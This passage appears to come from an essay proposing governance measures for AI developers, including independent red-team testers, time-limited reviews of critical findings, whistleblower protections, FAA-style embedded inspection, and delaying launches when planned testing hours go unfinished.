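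Developers can keep the rule and still make reporting easier for staff. The people who find weaknesses could work for someone with no stake in the launch. A critical entry could start a review with a deadline of, say, two days, in which an independent person confirms the severity and looks for an interim protection, so that the reporter alone doesn't cancel the launch. California's law forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation. Employees in other jobs may be the ones who notice a problem, but they have fewer protections under the law.

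The FAA didn't rely on Boeing's figures alone. Whitaker said in May 2024 that its oversight would shift from auditing towards inspection and "talking to folks on the floor". An embedded evaluator could likewise inspect work and talk to staff at an AI developer. The developer could also apply its stop rule to missing tests. If testers had planned 400 hours of attacks on a model and completed only 150, the launch would wait, even with no critical action open.
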